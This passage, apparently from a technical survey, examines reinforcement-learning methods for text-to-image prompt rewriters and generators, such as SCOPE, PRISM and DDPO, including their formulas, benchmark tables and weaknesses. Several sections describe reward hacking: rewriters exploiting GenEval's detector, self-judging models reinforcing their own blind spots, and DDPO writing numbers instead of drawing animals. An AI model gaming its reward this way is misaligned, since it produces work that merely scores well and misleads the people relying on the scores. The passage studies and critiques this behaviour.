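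Supervised training alone brought the overall score to 0.69, GRPO alone to 0.72 and the two together to 0.76. When Wu and colleagues ran GRPO on a rewriter that skipped the reasoning, it scored 0.68, no better than the untrained model, compared with 0.72 with the reasoning. GRPO reached 0.70 with ImageReward as the only visual scorer and 0.69 with only GPT-4V, so combining the two scorers helped a little.

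They also give a mathematical argument for reasoning, namely that it makes the reward less variable and so reduces the number of samples needed for training. The argument starts from a standard identity for the variance of the reward r when each output includes some reasoning H:

variance of r = average variance of r for a fixed H + variance, across different H, of the average r

For a rewriter that reasons, RePrompt's proof includes only the first term on the right. The second term belongs in the total as well, because RePrompt writes new reasoning for each output. Omitting it would be correct if all the outputs for a prompt shared the same reasoning. The evidence for reasoning therefore comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

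On an A100, RePrompt increased the time to produce an image from 20 seconds to 30. Methods that generate many images for each request can score much higher, but they use more compute. For example, *RAISE* (2026) raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.94 without training, but it generated an average of 18.6 images per prompt.

### One score for a whole prompt

RePrompt's training computes a single advantage for each output and applies it to every token. This makes credit assignment, or working out which parts of an output contributed to its reward, difficult. Suppose a rewrite reads "six green turtles on a wide sandy beach", and the image shows a perfect beach with eight turtles. If the reward is below the group's average, training makes all the words less likely, including those that produced the beach. Such mistakes tend to average out over many samples, because useful phrases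 lead to good images more often than useless ones. But every sample requires a new image, and a group contains only a few samples.

In *SCOPE*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to improve credit assignment without generating more images. They argue that tokens are the wrong unit for assigning credit, because a phrase like "six green turtles" describes one requirement but GRPO treats each of its tokens separately. Their rewriter, based on Qwen3-8B, puts vertical bars between phrases as it writes, and a program removes the bars before the prompt reaches the generator. SCOPE uses plain GRPO for outputs with missing or misplaced bars, which made up fewer than 1% of training outputs.

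The method first measures how the latest update changed the probability of each token:

change = log π_now(token) − log π_before(token)

It averages the change over all the tokens in a phrase. Calling this average b, it then computes

v = clip( exp(k × b), 0.8, 1.2 )

w = v / (average of v over all the tokens in the prompt)

where k controls how strongly the weight responds to a change. Finally, SCOPE multiplies the advantage of the whole rewrite by w for every token in the phrase. The division makes the average weight exactly 1, so the method moves credit between phrases without changing the total. Training treats the weights as constants, which means that the policy can't improve its objective by manipulating them.

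### A two-phrase example

Take the turtle prompt with a bar after "turtles", and assume that each word is one token and that k is 1.

| Phrase | Change for each token | Average | v | w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| six green turtles | 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.105 | 1.095 |
| on a wide sandy beach | −0.10, 0.00, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.951 | 0.943 |

The average of v over the eight tokens is (3 × 1.105 + 5 × 0.951) / 8, or about 1.009, and dividing each v by this average gives the last column. If the rewrite has an advantage of +1, each word about the turtles receives 1.095 and each word about the beach receives 0.943. "Green" gets the same weight as "six", although the probability of "green" rose much more. A phrase with an average change of 0.5 would have a v of 1.65, which clipping would reduce to 1.2.

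None of these weights depends on the image. Suppose again that the picture has eight turtles on a perfect beach and that the advantage is −1. The turtle phrase now receives −1.095 and the beach phrase −0.943. Training penalises the turtle phrase more, as it should, but only because the last update made that phrase more probable. If the update had favoured the beach phrase, that phrase would have received the larger penalty. SCOPE gives every token in a phrase the same weight and puts more of the advantage, whether positive or negative, on phrases that have just become more probable, without identifying which phrase caused an error.

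### The original prompt as a baseline

Each training group has eight members: seven rewrites and the user's original prompt. The generator starts from the same random noise for all eight, so differences between the images come from the prompts. The original prompt provides a comparison, but the policy isn't trained to produce it. Let r be a rewrite's reward, r₀ the reward of the original prompt and τ a fixed threshold. The advantage is

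r − r₀, if r₀ is below τ

(r − mean of the rewrites) / standard deviation of the rewrites, otherwise

and SCOPE clips either result to a fixed range.

If the original prompt scores 0.2 and all seven rewrites score 0.6, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal from the rewrites because their scores are equal. SCOPE gives each rewrite an advantage of +0.4. The first formula also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't turn tiny score differences into large advantages.

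Because the second formula ignores the original prompt, it can give a positive advantage to a rewrite that works worse than the user's own words. This happens to the best rewrite if, for example, the original scores 0.9, above the threshold, and the rewrites score between 0.5 and 0.7. On FLUX.1-dev the choice of formula made little difference. The GenEval score was 0.827 with only the first formula, 0.832 with only the second, and 0.841 with both combined.

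### SCOPE against plain GRPO

Jiao and colleagues trained rewriters for Qwen-Image, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1-dev. Their plain GRPO baseline used the same reward and training setup as SCOPE but gave every token the same weight.

| Benchmark and generator | Original prompts | Plain GRPO | SCOPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval, Qwen-Image | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, SD3 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
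| GenEval, FLUX.1-dev | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| T2I-CompBench, Qwen-Image | 0.6280 | 0.6247 | 0.6665 |
| T2I-CompBench, SD3 | 0.5442 | 0.5704 | 0.6161 |
| T2I-CompBench, FLUX.1-dev | 0.5072 | 0.5482 | 0.5929 |

SCOPE's largest gains over GRPO were in counting and position. With SD3, for instance, it raised the counting score from 0.58 to 0.79 and the position score from 0.57 to 0.83.

Training the rewriter with plain GRPO left Qwen-Image's T2I-CompBench score slightly below its score with users' original prompts. Jiao and colleagues think uniform updates distorted detailed descriptions. They also reproduced RePrompt's training with Qwen-Image and got 0.83 on GenEval, compared with 0.87 for the original prompts. When a generator already follows prompts well, a rewriter has less room to improve the results and can more easily make them worse.

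Several controls tested which part of SCOPE mattered. A rewriter that marked phrases but trained with uniform weights scored 0.90, 0.75 and 0.76 on the three generators, about the same as plain GRPO, so the marks alone did not help. Weighting each token by its own change in probability scored lower than plain GRPO. On Qwen-Image, phrases with random boundaries scored 0.86 and fixed blocks of three tokens scored 0.87, compared with 0.95 for the phrases the rewriter marked itself.

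The random-boundary result supports the use of real phrases, but it is surprisingly low. The largest possible weight in a prompt is only 1.5 times the smallest, and the average is always 1. Random weights within these limits should add a little noise to training, yet they erased GRPO's whole gain over plain prompts. Differences between training runs could explain some of this, and the published tables give one figure per method, with no range. The baseline may also have been weak, since plain GRPO's training score stayed between about 0.83 and 0.85 for the first 300 steps on Qwen-Image. Repeated runs would show how much of the gap comes from the phrase weights.

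Comparisons between SCOPE and RePrompt are even looser. SCOPE copies RePrompt's published scores for SD3 and FLUX.1-dev, but SD3 with plain prompts scored 0.69 in the RePrompt paper and 0.63 in the SCOPE paper. RePrompt's rewriter was also trained only with FLUX.1-dev.

### Changing the prompt during denoising

RePrompt and SCOPE give the generator one prompt for all its denoising steps. *Plug-and-Play Prompt Refinement via Latent Feedback for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Lee and Ye, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) introduced *PromptLoop*, which trains a vision-language model to revise the prompt during denoising. At selected steps, the model receives the user's prompt, the current prompt and a prediction of the finished image, and it writes a new prompt for the following steps. GRPO trains it using the final image's reward. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, plain prompts had an average ImageReward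 of 0.08. Training the model to write a single prompt raised this to 0.43, allowing five revisions raised it to 0.49, and including the predicted images in its input during training raised it to 0.63. After training, the model can write all the prompts in advance without any image input, so it has mostly learned what kind of wording suits each stage. ImageReward was also the training reward, and the gain on HPSv2, another preference scorer, was tiny. On GenEval, PromptLoop raised SDXL-Turbo's score only from 0.5445 to 0.5483, although a simplified RePrompt without the reasoning lowered it to 0.5101.

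### A rewriter borrowed from another generator

Jiao and colleagues also tested an existing rewriter that came with a different generator. *Z-Image* (2025), the technical report on that 6-billion-parameter generator, describes the rewriter as a vision-language model with written instructions. The developers kept the rewriter fixed and fine-tuned the generator on the rewritten prompts, so this generator, unlike others, had adapted to the rewriter's way of describing a scene.

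With the Z-Image rewriter, GenEval scores fell from 0.87 to 0.76 on Qwen-Image, from 0.63 to 0.42 on SD3 and from 0.65 to 0.44 on FLUX.1-dev. Even on the easiest prompts, which request a single object, SD3's success rate fell from 98% to 58%. On T2I-CompBench, Qwen-Image's average also fell, from 0.6280 to 0.6051, but SD3's rose from 0.5442 to 0.5677 and FLUX.1-dev's from 0.5072 to 0.5476.

The benchmarks give conflicting results even for the same skill. For FLUX.1-dev, the rewriter lowered GenEval's counting score from 0.72 to 0.56 but raised T2I-CompBench's score for numbers from 0.61 to 0.65. The two benchmarks use different prompts and scorers, and either difference could be the cause. Truncation could explain why the GenEval losses were larger on SD3 and FLUX.1-dev, the two generators with a CLIP encoder, but not why both improved on T2I-CompBench.

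GenEval's detector may also have scored some of the images incorrectly. Kamath and colleagues found that it scored FLUX.1-dev 10.1 points too low with plain prompts and 15.7 points too low with rewritten ones. For SD3 Medium, the error grew only from 5.4 to 6.7 points. If the Z-Image rewriter had a similar effect, detector error would account for only a small part of the 21-point losses.

Other rewriters have kept working when the generator changed. Kamath and colleagues used rewritten GenEval prompts from the developers of Bagel, another generator. By GenEval's own scoring, these prompts raised FLUX.1-dev from 62.9% to 79.6%, medium SD3 from 69.8% to 79.2% and Qwen-Image from 81.4% to 87.2%. RePrompt, which was trained only with FLUX.1-dev, raised SD3 from 0.69 to 0.75 and PixArt-Σ, a smaller generator, from 0.54 to 0.62. Clear descriptions of where things are seem to help many generators.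 The Z-Image result is a reason not to assume that every good rewriter will work with a new generator, but it isn't evidence that rewriters generally fail to.

The gains from reinforcement learning also look more modest next to the results from the Bagel prompts. FLUX.1-dev scored higher with these prompts than with RePrompt, although the comparison is rough because the image settings differed. Neither RePrompt nor SCOPE included the Bagel prompts as a baseline.

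### Training and testing on the same scorer

SCOPE's main weakness is that its reward comes from the evaluation programs of GenEval and T2I-CompBench, which also produce its test scores. Jiao and colleagues trained on 10,000 GenEval-style prompts and 4,200 prompts from T2I-CompBench's training set, then tested on prompts from neither set. Testing on new prompts can show whether the rewriter has memorised the old ones, but not whether it has learned to exploit the scorers, because the scorers make the same kinds of mistakes on the test images. The comparison with plain GRPO is still fair in one respect, since both methods used the same reward and SCOPE raised it further. These scores don't show whether people would find SCOPE's images more accurate.

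Kamath and colleagues found that, with the Bagel prompts, GenEval's detector scored Qwen-Image 7.6 points lower than people did. A rewriter could therefore gain several points without making the pictures any more correct, by learning to ask for views that the detector recognises, such as dining tables seen from above.

One of SCOPE's published examples could fit this pattern. Given a request for four handbags, the rewriter described them in a neat row, each on a white pedestal. Separating the bags probably helps the generator draw the right number, which benefits the user, but it would also make them easier for a detector to count. GenEval doesn't penalize the pedestals, which the user hadn't requested.

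RePrompt's GenEval result is stronger evidence in this respect, because its reward came from ImageReward and GPT-4V rather than GenEval's detector. However, the result is weakened by the training prompts, which followed the same templates as the test prompts. On T2I-CompBench, whose prompts are more varied, RePrompt raised FLUX.1-dev's spatial score from 0.25 to 0.33. It also raised SD3's spatial score from 0.28 to 0.33 but slightly lowered its colour and texture scores.

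An easy way to check SCOPE's gain over plain prompts would be to score its images with an unrelated vision-language model. If the gain shrank sharply, much of it would probably be specific to the original scorers. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), on training image generators to improve themselves, reports results from two judges, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B. It also uses InternVL to answer four yes/no questions about each test image to detect visual styles that the user hadn't requested. Similar questions could be used to detect pedestals.

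However, a second scorer can miss reward hacking. Lee and Ye compared PromptLoop with ReFL, which trains the generator itself on ImageReward. They thought some of ReFL's images looked like reward hacking, but HPSv2 and the aesthetic score did not clearly show the damage. On SDXL, the aesthetic score even rose from 6.07 to 6.29.

Human judgments can also measure how reliable a scorer is. *Generation Navigator* (2026) used the same automatic reviewer to train and test an image-generation system, and compared the reviewer's scores with people's choices between pairs of images. Excluding ties, the two agreed about 70.3% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the reviewer is informative, but it differs from people often enough to leave many errors that training can exploit.

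The most direct test of SCOPE would be to show people its images alongside those from plain prompts and plain GRPO, without revealing which is which. With 553 images per system and three people judging each, as in Kamath and colleagues' design, this would take about 5,000 judgments per generator. The sample would have to include images that the detector had passed. *EPIC* re-examined only images that GenEval had failed, which can uncover undeserved failures but not undeserved passes, the greater concern when the rewriter has trained on the detector. The judges would also need to say whether each image contained anything important that the prompt didn't mention.

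Such a test on Qwen-Image would need harder prompts than GenEval's, because even a perfect rewriter could raise the model's human-judged GenEval score by less than eight points. GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". When people judged a sample of images generated from these prompts, the best of eight generators got every part of the prompt right only 35.8% of the time.

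## Rewriters that judge their own images

RePrompt and SCOPE take their rewards from outside the rewriter, using preference scorers, GPT-4V or benchmark programs. A self-rewarding rewriter instead uses a single vision-language model to rewrite the user's prompt and to score the image that a frozen generator makes from it. The model may overlook its own mistakes and so keep rewarding them.

### One model in two roles

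In *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model VILA-1.5-8B to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first used supervised training on about 104,000 pairs of plain and rewritten prompts and 52,000 examples of judging. A larger model, VILA-40B, generated the example judgments of images, and they kept only those that agreed with a known answer, such as a human choice in the Pick-a-Pic collection.

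In the next stage, the model produces eight rewrites of each prompt, and the generator turns each into an image. The model views each image next to the one from the original prompt and gives it three scores from 0 to 5, for its looks, how much people would like it as a response to the prompt, and whether it has the right objects, numbers and relationships. The model repeats the scoring three times, and a program averages the results and adds up the three scores. The rewrites with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair, unless the totals are equal.

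Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs instead of numerical rewards. For a preferred rewrite y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it minimises

−log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

where π_ref is a reference copy of the model and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. It falls to about 0.63 if the preferred rewrite becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable. The scores themselves don't appear in the formula, so a gap of a third of a point counts as much as a gap of five. Yang and colleagues note that most images from rewritten prompts score 3 or 4, which suggests that many pairs rest on small differences.

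Training ran for two rounds. The first used 10,000 prompts, and the second used 20,000, with the updated model judging the images. The model also compared pairs of its own judgments about the same images, and DPO trained it to prefer the more accurate and complete one.

| Prompts (Beautiful-Prompt test set) | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5.50 | 20.74 | 0.27 |
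| After supervised training | 5.95 | 20.79 | 0.25 |
| After round one | 6.31 | 20.81 | 0.24 |
| After round two | 6.59 | 20.86 | 0.24 |

The images scored much higher on the aesthetic predictor, but their PickScore rose by only 0.12. By the usual formula for preference scorers, that means about a 53% chance that people choose the new image. Similarity to the original prompt fell, and it fell further, to 0.22, when Yang and colleagues removed the score for matching the prompt, so that score did limit the drop.

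Twenty volunteers also chose the more appealing of two images. They preferred the second-round model's images to the supervised model's about 55% of the time, but the study did not ask them whether the images matched the prompts.

The rewriter also developed a habit of using the word "fantasy", which appeared 2,291 times in its rewrites of about 2,000 test prompts. It turned a request for an astronaut riding a horse into a fantasy character portrait with more horses in the background. The supervised data may have taught the model this style, but judging its own images did not correct it.

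### PRISM's diagnoses and scores

PRISM (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a written diagnosis. Its model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores an image from 1 to 10 for meaning, aesthetics and human preference, and explains each score. PRISM can rewrite a user's prompt directly, or it can generate an image first, diagnose it and then revise the prompt.

The supervised stage trains the model on four tasks: rewriting prompts, diagnosing and scoring images, scoring images without explanation, and revising a prompt in response to a diagnosis. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes eight rewrites per prompt, and a copy of the model frozen at the end of the supervised stage scores the resulting images. This stage uses GSPO, which computes advantages as GRPO does but clips one probability ratio for the whole rewrite instead of one per token.

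PRISM combines the three scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in an unusual way. Let r be the list of scores and w the weights, 0.5 for meaning and 0.25 each for aesthetics and preference. Then

ideal = 1 − ‖w × (1 − r)‖ / ‖w‖

worst = 1 − max( w × (1 − r) ) / max(w)

R = α × ideal + (1 − α) × worst

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares and α sets the balance. The first part measures the distance from perfect scores, and the second looks only at the largest weighted shortfall.

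Suppose one image shows six plain turtles, as requested, and scores 0.8 for meaning and 0.6 for both aesthetics and preference. Another shows eight beautiful turtles and scores 0.5 for meaning and 0.9 for both aesthetics and preference. A weighted average gives both images 0.70. PRISM's "ideal" part gives the first image 0.72 and the second 0.59. Its "worst" part gives them 0.80 and 0.50, so the first image scores higher whatever α is.

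With a plain weighted sum as the reward, PRISM scored 88.1 on TIFA, slightly below the supervised model's 88.9. The combined reward raised PRISM's score to 91.4 with almost no change in the aesthetic score.

The main results use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the generator and come entirely from automatic scorers. Every rewriter in the table had access to an image generated from the original prompt.

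| Rewriter | TIFA | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward | CLIP similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1 | 0.449 | 0.989 | 0.282 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without training | 87.5 | 0.511 | 1.176 | 0.261 |
| GPT-4o without training | 90.3 | 0.532 | 1.198 | 0.275 |
| PRISM, supervised stage only | 88.9 | 0.529 | 1.252 | 0.278 |
| PRISM | 91.4 | 0.555 | 1.285 | 0.299 |

Most of the TIFA gain required no training, and self-rewarding added 2.5 points to the supervised model's score. Unlike the VILA rewriter, PRISM also increased similarity to the original prompt. Results were similar with a second generator, FLUX.2-klein. PRISM kept about three-quarters of its ImageReward gain without the diagnosis at test time, so it had learned much of the information that the diagnoses provided.

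### What PRISM's judge learned from

PRISM's judge was trained on scores from other models. An aesthetic predictor supplied the aesthetics score, and the preference score was an average of ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. Tang and colleagues then evaluated the final images with the same three preference models and an aesthetic score. High results on these four measures are therefore weak evidence that people would like the images, as with SCOPE's benchmark scores. TIFA and T2I-CompBench are more independent, although PRISM's meaning scores also came from yes/no questions like TIFA's.

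The meaning scores also penalise images for lacking details the user never asked for. The researchers created plain prompts by shortening detailed ones, for example reducing "three red apples on the left side of a wooden table, close-up shot" to "apples on a table", and then scored the short prompt's image against the long prompt. A picture of two green apples matches the short prompt but loses points for number and colour, which teaches the judge to treat missing details as errors. In one published example, the diagnosis of a picture of "A fantasy castle in the forest" lists the lack of glowing windows as a weakness, and the revised prompt adds glowing windows, fireflies and mist.

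### A separate judge that compares pairs

A separate judge can be much larger than the rewriter. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling*, used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to judge images for rewriters of various sizes. They found scores for single images too noisy, so the judge always compared two images made for the same user prompt.

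The rewriter produces five candidates, which gives 20 ordered pairs of images. Each pair is compared in both orders, so any bias towards the first image should cancel out. For each criterion, the better image gains a point and the worse one loses one. The general rewriter uses three criteria: image quality, overall match with the prompt, and the accuracy of details such as counts and positions. The candidates with the highest and lowest totals become a DPO pair. This takes 60 comparisons per prompt, or 3.6 million over six rounds of 10,000 prompts. The method has no supervised stage because early tests suggested that adding one reduced exploration.

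GPT-4o compared the final images with those of DALL·E 3 on 500 real user prompts. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the rewriter and FLUX.1-schnell as the generator, the win rate for matching the prompt rose from 0.419 to 0.561. Adding aesthetics as a fourth criterion raised the win rate for looks from 0.476 to 0.818 but lowered the win rate for matching back to 0.424. When a user asked for a fat man in a suit watching iguanas in a petting zoo, this version put him in a golden chair among fountains and waterfalls and left out "fat". The judge was the same for both versions, so the drop in matching came from the choice of criteria.

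The judge is also instructed to ignore content the user didn't request unless it overwhelms the main subject. Over six rounds, the prompt "an anime girl in a kimono" gained cherry blossoms and a serene Japanese garden.

On GenEval, the rewriter raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.70 to 0.79. Rewriters trained with other generators scored between 0.74 and 0.79 on FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 0.67 for plain prompts. But Janus-Pro's GenEval score fell from 0.79 to 0.68, even though its T2I-CompBench++ scores improved. Chen and colleagues suspect that Janus-Pro had overfitted to GenEval, in which case rewriting would remove the prompt wording it had been fitted to.

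### Critiques at test time

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the prompt only after generating a first image. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on people's choices between images. They told a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which image people had preferred, and it wrote an explanation with scores. They then checked whether the explanation alone was enough to identify the preferred image. About 28% of the explanations failed, including some that described things absent from the images. The critic learned from the rest to write explanations without being told which image people preferred.

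In use, the critic scores an image from 1 to 4 on up to four criteria: faithfulness to the prompt, visual quality, lettering and, for edits, faithfulness to the source image. It also writes a critique and a revised prompt. If any score is below 3, the generator tries once more with the revised prompt. The critique takes about 0.4 seconds.

The published tests of this loop used image editing, where the user supplies a picture and an instruction, so they are only indirect evidence for text-to-image prompts. On PICA-Bench, which tests whether edits respect physics, the loop raised the score of the editor Flux.1 Kontext from 41.07 to 48.12. Rewriting before seeing any output gave 45.28, and training the editor itself with reinforcement learning gave 44.25. Critiquing the output helped more than rewriting blind here, although the two rewriters were also trained differently.

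### Shared blind spots

After its supervised stage, a self-judging rewriter needs only new prompts, not new human labels. It still depends on earlier human labels, because the VILA judge learned partly from human choices and PRISM's judge learned from scorers trained on human choices.

Some researchers also argue that a model is well suited to judging its own images. *Read It Back* (2026) applies this idea to models that both generate and understand images. Such a model scores its image by how likely the original prompt is given that image, and the paper argues that this reward is better calibrated to the images the model produces. *SRUM* (2025) also has such models judge their own images, both as a whole and in detail. The argument is weaker for the VILA rewriter and PRISM because a separate generator makes their images.

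The main objection is that the rewriter and the judge have the same weaknesses. If a model can't tell six turtles from eight, it picks the prettiest of several images with the wrong count. Training then reinforces the wording that produced that image, and the model never learns that the number needs attention when it rewrites a prompt. This error is systematic, so it doesn't average out over thousands of prompts. A separate judge could also miscount, but it is less likely to share all of the rewriter's weaknesses.

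Models also tend to favour their own work. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 photographs and score the captions. After adjusting for how high each judge's scores were overall and how good each captioner was, they found that every model favoured its own captions. Some also favoured those of related models, and combining several judges reduced the bias. The experiment tested judgements of text, so it applies to a self-rewarding rewriter mainly if the judge can read the rewritten prompt. PRISM's formulas give the judge both prompts, but its scoring template has room for only one.

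Yang and colleagues tested their judge against human choices in Pick-a-Pic. It matched those choices 48.0% of the time before training, 66.1% after the supervised stage and 66.4% after the first DPO round. The trained judge is informative but still wrong about a third of the time, and self-training barely improved it. The test also used existing images, not those from the model's own rewrites, where any weaknesses shared by the rewriter and the judge would do the most harm. In another experiment, self-judging led to a higher aesthetic score than a fixed judge (6.59 compared with 6.26), but the aesthetic predictor can't detect errors such as a wrong number of turtles.

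Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison with PRISM, which scored 91.4 on TIFA when it judged itself and 90.0 when an unnamed external vision-language model supplied the reward. This is some evidence that shared blind spots don't do serious harm. But if the external model had not learned from the same scorers as PRISM's judge, the difference may partly reflect that training rather than self-judging.

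Chen and colleagues came closer to a real test, because their evaluator, GPT-4o, could catch errors peculiar to the training judge. After round six, its ratings of image quality and aesthetics began to fall, while its ratings of how well images matched the prompt kept rising. Quality was one of the training criteria, so the rewriter could have begun to exploit the judge, though the researchers point to a trade-off between criteria and to overfitting from reusing prompts. Their results also hint that a rewriter may not benefit from being related to the judge. Rewriters based on Qwen2.5, the judge's language model family, had average win rates of 0.387 to 0.409, about the same as plain prompts (0.401), while Llama 3 rewriters reached 0.499 to 0.510. But Qwen2.5 may simply be worse at this task, and Qwen3 rewriters did better, at 0.442 to 0.492.

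A more direct test could follow *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), an earlier study of essays. In that study, the same language model wrote and scored successive drafts, human annotators scored them by the same criteria, and the gap between the two sets of scores measured reward hacking. To test a self-judging prompt rewriter, people would score images from each training round against the user's original request, and those scores would be compared with the model's. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report such a comparison.

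## DDPO: scoring an image by comparing its caption with the prompt

The rewriters described so far change the prompt without changing the generator's weights. Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which Black and colleagues introduced in May 2023 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, trains the generator itself. In their best-known experiment, a captioner described each image and a program compared the description with the prompt, so nobody had to label images. After training, the generator followed its prompts better, but it also drew almost everything as a cartoon. When the prompts asked for a specific number of animals, it learned to write the number instead of drawing that many animals.

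DDPO's results are dated, because it used Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, as the generator and an early version of LLaVA as the captioner. But later methods still treat denoising as a series of decisions, and DDPO's failures are among the clearest published examples of what can go wrong with a caption-based reward.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

A policy-gradient method has to calculate how a change in the weights affects the probability of an output. For a finished image this is intractable, because the calculation would have to cover every sequence of noisy images that could lead to it. An earlier approach, reward-weighted regression, avoided the problem by repeating the generator's ordinary training on its own images, with more weight on those with high rewards, but this only roughly maximises the expected reward. DDPO instead uses the probabilities of the individual denoising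 steps, which are easy to calculate.

The steps count down from T, which is pure noise, to 0, the finished image. Black and colleagues describe them in the standard terms of reinforcement learning:

| Term | Meaning in DDPO |
| --- | --- |
| State | The prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy image x_t |
| Action | The next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} |
| Policy | The normal distribution p_θ from which the generator draws x_{t−1} |
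| Reward | r(x₀, c) after the last step and 0 after every earlier one |

The rewards across the denoising steps add up to the score of the finished image, so maximising their expected sum is the same as maximising the expected reward J(θ).

The normal distribution makes each step simple. If μ is the mean that the network computes and σ is the fixed spread of the noise, then

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

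Suppose that for one of the numbers making up the image, the network computes a mean of 0.50 and the random draw gives 0.53. Training moves the mean towards 0.53 if the finished image scores better than average, and away from it if the image scores worse. The same happens for every number at every step, and the generator learns from the variation that the random draws produce.

### One update or several per batch

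Black and colleagues tested two formulas for the direction of the update. The simpler one, the score-function estimator, is

average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

where the sum runs over all the steps of one image. It is only correct for images from the current weights, so the generator has to make a new batch after every update. The importance-sampling estimator allows several updates per batch:

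average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σ ρ_t × ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

Here ρ_t is PPO's probability ratio, computed for one denoising step. If an update has made a step 1.5 times as likely, the old batch contains too few such steps, so DDPO compensates by weighting each one by ρ_t = 1.5. DDPO clips ρ_t as PPO does, but to a very narrow range, from 0.9999 to 1.0001.

Each round produced 256 images, each generated in 50 steps. The importance-sampling version split the images into four parts and made an update from each. Both versions replace the raw reward with an advantage, computed with the same formula as in GRPO, except that the mean and standard deviation for each prompt come from a running record of earlier rounds. DDPO needs this record because, with 135 prompts, each prompt gets only about two images per round.

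On three simpler rewards (small image files, large image files and a high aesthetic score), both versions of DDPO clearly beat reward-weighted regression for the same number of scored images. Importance sampling did slightly better than the score-function estimator, probably because it made more updates. The caption experiment used importance sampling.

### Turning a caption into a reward

For the caption reward, LLaVA receives the image with the question "what is happening in this image?" and writes a short answer. The reward is the BERTScore similarity between that answer and the prompt.

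Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed this measure to recognise paraphrases. A language model turns each token of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the token's context, and a program computes the cosine similarity between every token in one text and every token in the other. Recall asks how well the caption covers the prompt:

recall = average, over the tokens of the prompt, of the highest similarity to any token in the caption

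Precision swaps the two texts, so it measures how well the prompt covers the caption. Black and colleagues used recall. The table gives a worked example for the prompt "a dog washing dishes", with invented but plausible similarities.

| Caption | a | dog | washing | dishes | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a dog washing dishes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a cartoon dog in a hat washing dishes under a rainbow | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
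| a dog standing in a kitchen | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Leaving out the activity lowers recall by 0.12. Adding a cartoon style, a hat and a rainbow lowers it by only 0.04, because the extra words slightly change the context of the others. Recall doesn't include a match for "hat" or "rainbow", but precision would. If the five added words had an average similarity of 0.75 to their closest match in the prompt, and the other six words 0.96, precision would be about 0.86.

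Still, a good reason to prefer recall is that a caption of an ordinary photograph usually includes details the prompt didn't specify, such as a kitchen or a window. Precision would penalise the generator for adding them, and could even push the images towards empty backgrounds. But with recall, the generator can add almost anything to an image with little loss of reward, as long as LLaVA's caption still includes what the prompt asked for.

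Raw BERTScores also fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues suggest stretching them with the formula (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. If b were 0.85, the scores of 0.96 and 0.88 in the table would become 0.73 and 0.20. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but would not affect DDPO's training, because DDPO subtracts the prompt's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the rescaling.

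### Dolphins on bicycles

The training prompts combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. During training, the images began to match the prompts much better. For example, an animal that had stood next to a bicycle might later be shown riding it. The average BERTScore also rose, but less strikingly.

Before training, the generator had never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues argue that it would have been unlikely to learn these prompts if trained on them alone, because it would have received no reward to learn from, and that the improvement must have carried over from easier prompts. This argument would be conclusive if the scorer only passed or failed each image. But BERTScore gives partial credit, so a dolphin beside a bike could score higher than a dolphin in the sea. Transfer between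 prompts is still the more natural explanation, but Black and colleagues do not report the simple test of training on the dolphin prompt alone.

The training also helped with subjects and activities that were not in the training prompts. Published samples show a capybara washing dishes, a duck taking an exam, and everyday objects in place of animals. The evidence for the caption reward consists of such samples. Black and colleagues measured transfer only for the aesthetic reward, where the gain carried over very well to 38 new animals and less well to 50 everyday objects.

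In *Towards Better Alignment*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO on 45 of the 135 animal prompts, using CLIPScore as the reward, and tested it on the rest. The average CLIPScore rose from 0.352 to 0.370. For prompts about the positions of objects, it rose from 0.298 to 0.313 on new prompts, but for coloured fruit and vegetables it hardly changed, from 0.317 to 0.318. Because CLIPScore was used in both training and testing, these figures are better evidence of how DDPO performs on new prompts than of whether people would see an improvement.

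### The drift to cartoons

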